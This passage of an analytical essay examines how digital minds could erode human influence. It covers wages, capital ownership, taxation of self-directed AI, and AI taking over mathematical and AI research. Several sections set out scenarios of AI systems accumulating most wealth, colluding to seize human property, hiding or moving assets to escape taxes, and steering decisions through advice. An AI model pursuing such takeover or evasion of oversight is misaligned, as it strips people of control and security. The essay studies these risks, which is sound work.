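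Restrepo is more doubtful that customers will prefer humans. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a system that matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He still expects people to do some work, perhaps in hospitality and live performance, because so many would be available for it that their wages would be too low to make automation worthwhile.

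The two sides disagree about what customers are paying for. If a diner wants good service, a machine can eventually compete, and its cost limits the waiter's wage. If the diner wants a human waiter, no machine is a substitute, and both the wage and labor's share of income are safe as long as diners keep that preference and have money to spend. Digital minds that controlled their own spending would have no obvious reason to prefer a human waiter.

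### Bottlenecks

"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, argues that growth may be limited less by what an economy does well than by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Workers benefit if this bottleneck is work that only people can do, but if it is land, energy or machinery, they have to compete for it.

Korinek and Suh's model shows how much human-only tasks can do for wages. With their parameter values, wages keep rising as long as machines take over no more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and they rise fastest at 9%. Below 9%, labour also keeps a stable share of income. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output, so the share shrinks toward zero. (The paper has it rising to one in this range, but its own growth rates rule that out.)

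Land has the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario. Adding land to the simplest model shows why. If its supply is fixed and it receives 10% of income, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers the wage by only 21%, which better technology could easily offset. But rent per acre rises almost eightfold, so an hour's work pays for only a tenth as much land as before. Food and housing need land, so their prices could rise much faster than average.

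Barnett worries that human wages could fall below subsistence in the long run. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pressed on scarce farmland and kept most people close to subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because workers starved and labour became scarcer. Once digital minds can do the same work, wages could fall to the cost of running them, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett thinks fast innovation could keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These odds are personal guesses, not derived from the model, and they cover only wages, not income from dividends or public support.

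Another objection is that the labour share will fall but not vanish. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that it could reach zero only under one of two extreme conditions. Either machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or capital keeps growing forever because returns never fall below what savers demand. He thinks fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete sooner. A $100 chip that loses 10% of its value in a year has to earn $15 to give its owner a 5% return, while one that loses 40% has to earn $45. Rapid obsolescence therefore makes digital workers more expensive and raises the ceiling on human wages.

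Albrecht is right that Restrepo's result needs computing power to grow without limit, but his argument still allows labour's share to fall a long way. He finds it plausible that capital's share could reach 60% or 70%, which would leave labour with 40% or 30%. In the simplest model, the human share falls to 6% with only nine digital workers for every person.

### Slow adoption

Delaying automation can protect wages because it gives capital time to build up. Korinek and Suh work out what a government would do in their baseline AGI scenario if it cared only about wage growth. It would let automation proceed freely for about 14 years and then hold it back, and wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually amount to almost everything the economy could have produced.

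A shortage of chips has a similar effect without any policy. In Restrepo's model, if limited computing power holds automation back, workers move gradually from one task to another and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited only by software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay.

### The labour share and jobs in 2026

The US labour share, the portion of output paid to workers, is at its lowest since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*) and 52.7% for the third (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7%.

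All the models predict that labor's share of income will fall, but so do many explanations unrelated to AI, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not separate the causes. The other figures look ordinary. Hours worked rose slightly over the year, and productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. Productivity should be growing much faster if large numbers of digital workers were joining the economy.

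Studies that look for the effect of AI itself have found little change in total employment. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, Yale's Budget Lab found in June that AI use had no clear relationship with changes in US employment or unemployment. The International Labour Organization concluded in the same month that large-scale displacement remained limited. The clearest warning comes from a Stanford study of US payroll records up to June. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in less exposed jobs, mainly because firms were hiring fewer young people into the exposed jobs. The researchers describe this as an early indicator and do not claim that AI caused it.

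Call centres are a good place to look for AI replacing workers, since chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after never doing so between 2009 and then. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. This makes a general slump in office work an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centres.

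Most workers who leave do not move up. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who change jobs in these countries reach technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The trend is the opposite in the Philippines, one of the largest call-centre countries. Its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, or nearly 4%, and now employ 1.68 million. The industry's own association gives the same total and credits AI with helping the sector (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says of the sector that AI "is fueling its expansion" (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). But Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*,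 reports that job growth is slowing while export revenue still rises, and the industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The Straits Times article describes that cut as partly a correction of an overambitious target.

Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes business-process work as well as calls, and the worldwide decline began in rich countries, which may be sending more of their remaining calls abroad. AI can also both help workers and replace them in the same office. A 2025 study that Punongbayan cites found that AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Handling the same number of calls then takes 13% fewer people, so a country keeps all its jobs only if it attracts 15% more calls. For the Philippines, many of those calls would have to come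 from the United States, where Congress is considering a Keep Call Centers in America bill.

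## Whether people could keep influence by owning capital

Falling wages hurt people who live by working, but digital minds also make buildings, machines and companies more productive, so people who live on rent, interest or dividends can gain. Hanson argued in 1994 that if ordinary people held roughly the same mix of property as the economy as a whole, their income from it would rise by more than their wages fell, and they could stop working and still "get richer and richer".

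The simplest model of wages can be used to estimate roughly how much capital people would need to keep their incomes from falling. With capital fixed, adding nine digital workers per person cuts a $50,000 wage to $20,000, but each unit of capital earns about four times as much as before. Someone who earned $40,000 from work and $10,000 from investments would then get about $56,000. People break even if about 17% of their original income came from investments. These figures leave out the digital workers' own earnings, which are more than half of all income in this example. Some of that income could also reach people.

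Hanson suggested that people could share in the income from copies' work by lending to them. The contract lawyer's copy paid $5,000 of her $8,000 wage to whoever had lent her the price of her hardware, so anyone with shares in the lending firm would live partly off her work. To protect themselves, lenders could refuse anyone whose fellow copy had defaulted on purpose, or lend to a whole family of copies at once. People who own nothing could trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. Hanson predicted that many people would not bother and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake. Even if all went well, he expected people who did not copy themselves to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage", which would lose ground relative to others without becoming poorer.

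### Who owns capital now

Few people own the mix that Hanson had in mind. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes how unequal ownership already is. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that US households own, and the poorer half of the population holds 1%. The poorer half has about half of its wealth in housing, which will probably gain little from automation, since a modest house in Kansas City does not help make chips, robots or energy.

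The essay takes its argument from the economist Thomas Piketty, who wrote in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as owners add more, each hammer earns less and wages rise for the people who can swing them. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the US. Once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and this process no longer limits inequality.

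If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has it all. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising after that, because the rich can also invest in private companies that are closed to everyone else. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive.

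In Economic Forces, Brian Albrecht objected that the essay skips to the end of the process. He expects people to keep earning wages for decades at least, in an economy that ordinary economics can describe. He is right to separate the two periods, but unequal ownership causes trouble long before wages disappear. If capital's share of income rose from 40% to 70%, labour's share would halve, and half of the population owns almost no company shares to make up the difference.

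### How wealth shares drift

Trammell and Patel mostly discuss how people would divide wealth among themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replied that this assumes people will remain the main owners. If AI systems are allowed to own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all the capital, because the best returns will go to systems instructed to seek them.

This could happen without anyone taking anything from anybody. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and self-owning digital minds with 1%. Human wealth grows continuously at 5% a year and digital wealth at 15%. After t years,

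*human share of wealth = 99 / (99 + e^(0.1 × t))*

where e is about 2.718 and 0.1 is the gap between the two growth rates.

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.7 times |
| 46 | 50% | 10 times |
| 60 | 20% | 20 times |
| 80 | 3% | 55 times |
| 100 | 0.4% | 148 times |

People's share of wealth hardly seems to change for the first two decades, and people get richer throughout. The gap between the growth rates matters much more than the starting share. If people started with 99.9% of wealth, their share would take 23 more years to fall to half. If digital wealth grew at 7% a year instead of 15%, the fall to half would take 230 years in total.

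People could fall behind even if digital minds were no better at investing. Both groups could earn 15%, but people would lose ground if they spent two-thirds of their returns while digital minds reinvested everything. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to those who start out richest, save patiently, take enough risk to grow without going bust, and bind their heirs to do the same. They had human dynasties and charitable trusts in mind, but apart from starting out rich, the description fits digital minds better, because people have to spend money on food and their heirs tend to spend what they inherit. Trammell and Patel also say that AI systems may find it easier to commit to a policy, and the selection that Hanson expected among emulations would favour the same habits.

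### Whether digital minds would have anything to save

The example assumes that digital minds start with 1% of all wealth. They might struggle to save that much from their wages. Competition leaves the lawyer's copy only $1,000 a year after paying for electricity and her loan. If the copies formed a union, an employer could hire copies of somebody who does not want to join. The minds would then do the work while the wealth went to whoever owned the hardware, the power stations and the loans.

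If the lawyer's copy invested a surplus of $1,000 a year at 15%, she would have about $4 million after 46 years. But a rival willing to keep only $500 a year would soon take her job, so she could not count on saving $1,000. An emulation would be better placed if it had legal rights over its own personality and could charge for the use of copies, or if it founded a company and kept shares in it. Laws that restricted copying would also keep wages up.

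Low wages for digital minds protect human owners as a group but do little for most people, because the wealth goes to those who own data centres and digital minds. On current figures, these owners are a small part of the population.

### Landowners and industrialists

Existing owners could also lose influence to newcomers, as landowners did in the Industrial Revolution. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this comparison in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Aristocrats began the period owning most of the capital and controlling the political system, and they could afford to invest in factories and railways. But within one or two centuries they had at most a minor influence, and in many countries this happened without any violence.

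According to Beren, farm yields were steady and familiar, so landowners could set rents that took nearly everything a tenant did not need to live on. They could not do this with factories, because someone who had only managed farms could not tell what a factory would earn. Landowners also competed with one another for tenants, so an industrialist paid an ordinary rent and kept the rest of the factory's profit. A human investor dealing with a company run by AI systems would be at a similar disadvantage.

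Landowners could in principle have bought a share of every new business. But many industrialists started with a small loan and grew on their own profits, so they had little need for outside investors. Index funds today also miss most startups, because they hold large public companies. Beren argues that the old owners are diluted even if newcomers keep only a small part of the total. If newcomers keep 1% in each "economic generation", the old owners' share falls by half in 69 generations. He thinks newcomers usually capture more than half of the value. At 50%, the old owners would have less than 1% left after seven generations, and faster growth makes each generation shorter.

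The comparison is weakened by a legal difference. Industrialists could own what they built, but AI systems cannot yet do so. For now, the newcomers whose wealth is outgrowing older fortunes are the human founders and staff of AI companies. The argument applies to digital minds only once they own themselves, or effectively do. Beren sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that serve no owner, and expects them to arise through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. He would use regulation to prevent populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He also doesn't think the landowners' fate was terrible, since their descendants have modern medicine and cheap travel and probably live better than their ancestors did.

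### Whether the law would go on protecting human owners

All of these calculations assume that property stays safe. Hanson argued that short people leave tall people alone out of self-interest as well as friendship. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next, and nobody could be sure where it would end. He thought the same self-interest would restrain digital minds that live among people, and he compared the danger to the chance that today's children will grow up and refuse to repay their student loans. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners. He therefore advised against treating emulations as property or taxing them especially heavily.

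One objection to Hanson's comparison is that short and tall people need each other and are about equally strong, whereas laws may protect owners only while they are useful or able to defend themselves. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Zvi adds that digital minds could respect one another's property while agreeing to take people's, and that groups with wealth but no power have often had their property taken this way. This is a good answer to Hanson because digital minds could easily distinguish themselves from humans, so they would have less reason than short people to fear that the next purge would target them.

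Trammell and Patel also suggest that people who are no longer needed to produce anything could still have a say in how wealth is shared, because they may be able to destroy a great deal, for example with biological weapons. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in a comment on the essay that such weapons hurt people much more than they hurt a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to prevent a large, free human population from existing. His objection is convincing, and the threat of a plague would be a poor way to protect people's savings.

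The temptation to seize human wealth depends on how large it is compared with what digital minds own. In the wealth example, taking everything people own would multiply digital minds' holdings about fourteenfold in year 20, double them in year 46, and increase them by less than half a percent in year 100. By then, mild goodwill or a habit of keeping contracts might be enough to protect human property. People would be in most danger if they stopped being useful while they still owned a large share of the wealth.

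### Owning without deciding

Even people whose property rights are secure may decide very little about what they own. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, who know the company better and care more about it than an investor with small stakes in hundreds of firms. Beren expects the gap between owners and managers to widen when the managers are AI systems that work faster than people, coordinate more easily and operate in industries that no human investor understands. He suggests that people could pass the point of no return while they still own most of the economy on paper.

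Owners can also sell their shares, vote them, and spend the income. Spending is probably the most reliable way to keep some influence, because even a company run by machines has to make things its customers will buy. But spending makes it harder to keep up with digital minds that reinvest everything. Suppose a woman has $1 million that earns 15% a year. If she spends $100,000 of the $150,000, she decides what that money buys, and her wealth grows by 5%. To match the digital minds, she has to reinvest the whole $150,000. She then keeps her share of the world's wealth but loses most of the influence that came with it, because the AI system that manages her portfolio decides where the money goes.

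She could instruct the system to avoid arms makers, for example, or to favour companies in her own town. Those instructions have an effect only if she, or somebody she trusts, can tell whether the system followed them.

### Taxes on consumption and capital

Governments could also tax the new wealth and share it out, but they would have to change what they tax. If human labour receives 6% of national income, even a 100% tax on wages cannot raise more than that. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) works out which taxes should replace wage taxes, first while people are still the main consumers, and then after self-directed AI systems have begun to absorb much of what the economy produces.

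In the first stage, they recommend taxing consumption. With a 25% tax on purchases, a person with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from wages, dividends or old savings. The tax therefore works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. It does not discourage saving, because the rate is the same whenever people spend the money.

Governments could apply the same idea to AI services. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill for use. A 10% surcharge would raise 10 cents on each $1 of tokens. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so countries without a large AI company, such as Greece or Argentina, would also receive revenue. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts.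 If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers.

At present only the last of these methods would work, because outsiders cannot reliably count tokens, especially the hidden ones that a model produces while reasoning. Companies could also escape the tax by running open models on their own machines. Smaller countries might face retaliation, as European governments did when the United States threatened tariffs over their taxes on digital services.

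Both papers propose exempting business use so that the tax does not discourage investment. An accounting firm would pay no token tax on the digital mind that replaced its bookkeeper, although the firm's final customers would still pay ordinary sales tax. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a more efficient model does the same job with less computation but the same number of tokens. That argument supports a fixed charge per token, but the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so it would raise less from the same work as AI gets cheaper.

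Trammell and Patel want to tax capital itself, with the highest rates on the largest fortunes, because a flat tax on consumption would leave ownership as concentrated as before. Albrecht's main objection in Economic Forces is that workers would end up paying. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. With a 20% tax on income from capital, an investment has to earn 5% before tax, so savers fund fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. In the simplest model of wages, without digital workers or depreciation, the capital stock ends up 31% smaller and wages 14% lower. Workers would be about 2% worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

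This is a strong argument against the tax while most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages shrink, because workers then have less to lose. The tax would still slow growth, which Trammell and Patel accept.

Capital can also move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes almost a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much as the other. If capital earns 100%, as it might in a fully automated economy, it takes less than a year. Robot factories would not need to be near workers, so they could be built in deserts, oceans or space. Trammell and Patel therefore call for a worldwide tax, but fear that a country that refused to join could attract enough capital to outgrow all the countries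 trying to punish it.

They consider two taxes that would do less damage. One is a tax on natural resources such as land, which cannot leave the country, but these resources account for only about 5% of world income, which limits what the tax can raise. The other is an inheritance tax, which discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do, partly because about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. Zvi points out that with such advanced technology, the very rich might not die, in which case there would be no inheritance to tax.

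### Harvesting self-directed AI systems

Consumption taxes stop working once AI systems own most of the capital and spend the proceeds on projects of their own, because little of that spending is human consumption. For this second stage, Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. In their model, a self-directed AI system owns all the capital in the economy. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals, and the government taxes everything that is left, including the capital itself. People live on the revenue. A higher tax gives them more now, but it slows the growth of the capital that will pay for them later. The best rate turns out to be

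*tax rate = 1 − β*

where β is how much people value well-being next year compared with the same well-being now. A common estimate for β is 0.96, which gives a tax of 4% a year. Since this falls on wealth, it is much heavier than a 4% tax on profits.

For example, suppose the capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. At a rate of 4%, people receive 4.8% of the original capital in the first year, and their income then grows by about 15% a year. At 10%, they receive 12% in the first year, but their income grows by only 8% a year. After about 14 years, the lower rate pays more each year. The best rate depends heavily on the assumptions. If people care less about extra income as they get richer, they should take more of it early, and Korinek and Lockwood's example then gives a rate of about 11%.

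The model leaves out the hardest part, collecting the tax. It gives no weight to the AI system's own well-being, and the system responds to the tax only by growing more slowly. A system that owned all the capital in the economy could also hide its assets, move them or resist. Hanson's warning about heavy taxes on emulations applies here too.

The tax also does little for human ownership if people spend the revenue. If a government taxed the digital wealth in the earlier example at 4% a year and people spent the revenue, their share of all wealth would still fall to half, but after 77 years instead of 46. If they saved all of it, their share would stop falling at 40%.

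### Public funds and basic income

A government could save the revenue in a sovereign wealth fund, which holds investments on behalf of the public. Korinek and Lockwood recommend buying stakes in AI companies early, as insurance. The stakes would pay modestly if AI falls short of expectations, and a great deal if it transforms the economy and revenue from wage taxes collapses.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more drastic version, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, in June 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, it would give the public 50% ownership of the country's largest AI companies. Newsday describes the method as a one-time 50% tax on their stock. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and that the fund would pay every American $1,000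 a year from an expected 5% return.

A 5% return on $7 trillion is $350 billion, and paying $1,000 each to some 340 million people would use nearly all of it. That would leave little for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support. The fund would have to be about fifty times larger to replace a $50,000 wage for everyone.

In theory, a single surprise tax on existing capital does not discourage investment, because the owners have already invested. But Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical, since investors would worry about another one. If the Sanders tax also applied to companies that crossed the threshold later, it would not be a surprise to them, and a startup's investors would expect to lose half their shares if the company did well.

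The fund would also give the public some control. Quartz (2026) reports that a seven-person commission would use the fund's votes to oppose corporate actions that harm ordinary Americans. Like other shareholders, its members would find it hard to judge companies that AI systems run, but with half the votes they could at least dismiss the management.

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% of respondents supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, is more suspicious of such a fund, and suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that depended on AI dividends might well hesitate to pass a law that reduced them.

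Governments could also give the shares directly to individuals, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital. Some people would sell their shares and spend the money, and in a world without wages they could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people may spend what they own.

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, avoids that problem because there is nothing to sell. It could also be very cheap relative to the economy. If world output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. Zvi expects a very small tax to be enough for everyone to live in great comfort, as long as people can still enforce it. But he adds that once people have no leverage, the payment is charity. Recipients depend on a government that still wants to pay them, and a government that no longer needs their taxes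 may have less reason to. Shulman and Bostrom's argument about digital minds' strong claims to resources might suggest that self-owning digital minds could claim the income too. If they could, the same money would have to support a population that could double within months.

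## How research, advice and culture pass to digital minds

People could lose intellectual influence even if they kept their money. Intellectual work has roughly five steps: someone chooses a question, produces an answer, checks it, explains it and decides what to do about it. For example, a family doctor asks what is causing a patient's cough, suspects asthma, orders a breathing test, explains the result and prescribes an inhaler. A digital mind could take over any one of these steps while people kept the rest.

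As of late 2026, the transfer has gone furthest in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI systems produce many of the most important answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) that AI outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge". Two results from November 2026 illustrate how people and AI systems divide the work.

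### Minimum spanning trees

If a company wants to link a thousand towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible cable, the cheapest set that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. For decades, computer scientists sought a method that always finds this tree in linear time, meaning that a network twice as large takes twice as long, without making random choices. The best earlier method was slower than linear by a factor of less than five for any network anyone could build. A solution would make little practical difference, but the problem was famous. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

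Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution on 23 November. By their account, quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

Later the same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cited the result in work on finding the shortest routes from one point to all others. Its acknowledgement credits two versions of Astra with help on some of the proofs and on the writing. AI systems therefore contributed both to the discovery and to research that followed it within days.

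### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying one matrix by another. With the method taught in school, the work grows as n³, where n is the length of the grid's side, so doubling the sides multiplies the work by eight. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and later researchers brought the exponent down from 3 to just above 2.37. Many hoped the exponent could reach 2, the lowest possible value, since even writing down the answer takes n² steps.

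On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page paper, written by an unnamed internal model, proving that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Doubling the sides of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, and no method can make the work grow more slowly for large matrices. OpenAI had published the faster method in early October. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Rafael Pass then published an independent proof of that method.

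The paper also came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step of an argument. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the English one. The auditing site Go Check Yourself did some of this work, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding all 592 modules of the Lean proof and running them through two separate checking programs.

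After the paper was published, two outside mathematicians noticed a result in it that OpenAI had missed. On the way to its main result, the model had proved a new lower limit on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), this was the first limit of its kind to grow faster than the list, and mathematicians had wanted one since the 1970s. OpenAI's Lean files proved the limit for one kind of network but not for ordinary computer circuits, so Go Check Yourself added a formal proof connecting the two.

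| Step | Minimum spanning trees | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People, decades ago | People, by 1969; the list result came up along the way |
| Producing the answer | GPT-6.2 Astra | An unnamed OpenAI model |
| Checking it | The three authors | Lean and outside auditors; Pass re-proved the October result |
| Explaining it | The authors, who simplified the proof | The model wrote the paper; two outsiders saw what else was in it |
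| Deciding what to do | The authors published it, and other researchers cited it | OpenAI published it, and outsiders chose what to follow up |

### What is left for people who check

Checking lets people reject wrong answers, but this gives them little influence when the answers are nearly always right. If Khanna and his colleagues had found an error, they could have stopped a false result from spreading. Since they found none that mattered, their simplified explanation had more influence than their checking, because other researchers will learn the method from it.

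Digital minds may also take over the work of explaining research. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs, although some came with Lean certificates. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for as long as Aaronson had known her. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help, and had to ask Astra to piece together one of its central claims from statements scattered across it. If each result took a specialist two weeks to understand, all 372 would take about 14 years of specialist work.

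People have kept more control over choosing questions than over any other step of research. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture from the 1970s, which suggests both were working from problems people had already made famous. Moshkovitz can imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians whose creative ideas AI could help check and carry out. But good questions often come up while people are answering others, as the list result did, so people who no longer produce the answers may come across fewer good questions.

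Mathematical proofs are also unusually easy to check. Once the formal statement is right, a program can determine whether the proof is correct, whatever kind of mind wrote it. No such program can determine whether a proposed tax will raise wages or whether an operation is worth the risk to a patient. Anyone checking advice on these questions has to rely on judgement, evidence that may take years to arrive, or a second adviser.

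### AI research on AI

AI research is probably the most important field in which digital minds could gain influence, because progress there makes them better at everything else. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating inside Anthropic and then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

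METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

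METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through better methods as well as more computation. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, then

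*speed of improvement in methods = √(research labour × computation for experiments)*

With the same computation, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour, which is the top of Cotra's range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits well, but people judge their own speed badly. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Cotra's figure also depends on how much of the result labour accounts for. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the formula implies about six times as much labour if labour accounts for half of the result, but only four times as much if it accounts for two-thirds.

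METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life", so these figures do not mean that AI systems have taken charge of the research. For now, a researcher who gets ten times as much done gains influence, and the people losing it are mostly outside the company. Influence would pass from them to the company's staff before any passed to digital minds.

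Outsiders also know less about what is happening. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the main conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Even specialists had underestimated the change. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

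Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra, writing later that week, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

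### How advice moves influence

An adviser can gain most of the influence over a decision without having the authority to make it. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to send each of 1,000 patients to a specialist. The doctor is right 85% of the time and a digital adviser 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in about 185 cases. The adviser is right in about 142 of those and the doctor in about 43.

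If the doctor can't tell which disagreements the adviser gets wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time. The doctor still signs every referral, but the outcomes are the same as if the adviser had decided alone. The adviser doesn't need to manipulate anyone or be much more accurate than the doctor. If it were right 86% of the time, it would still be right in slightly more than half of the disagreements, although ignoring it would then make the doctor only slightly less accurate.

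The doctor can keep some influence by knowing things the adviser doesn't, such as that a patient is terrified of hospitals. The doctor can also tell the adviser what to aim for, such as missing fewer cancers even if that means more unnecessary tests. Both depend on the doctor having time to think about individual patients. The same applies to managers and officials who approve recommendations.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

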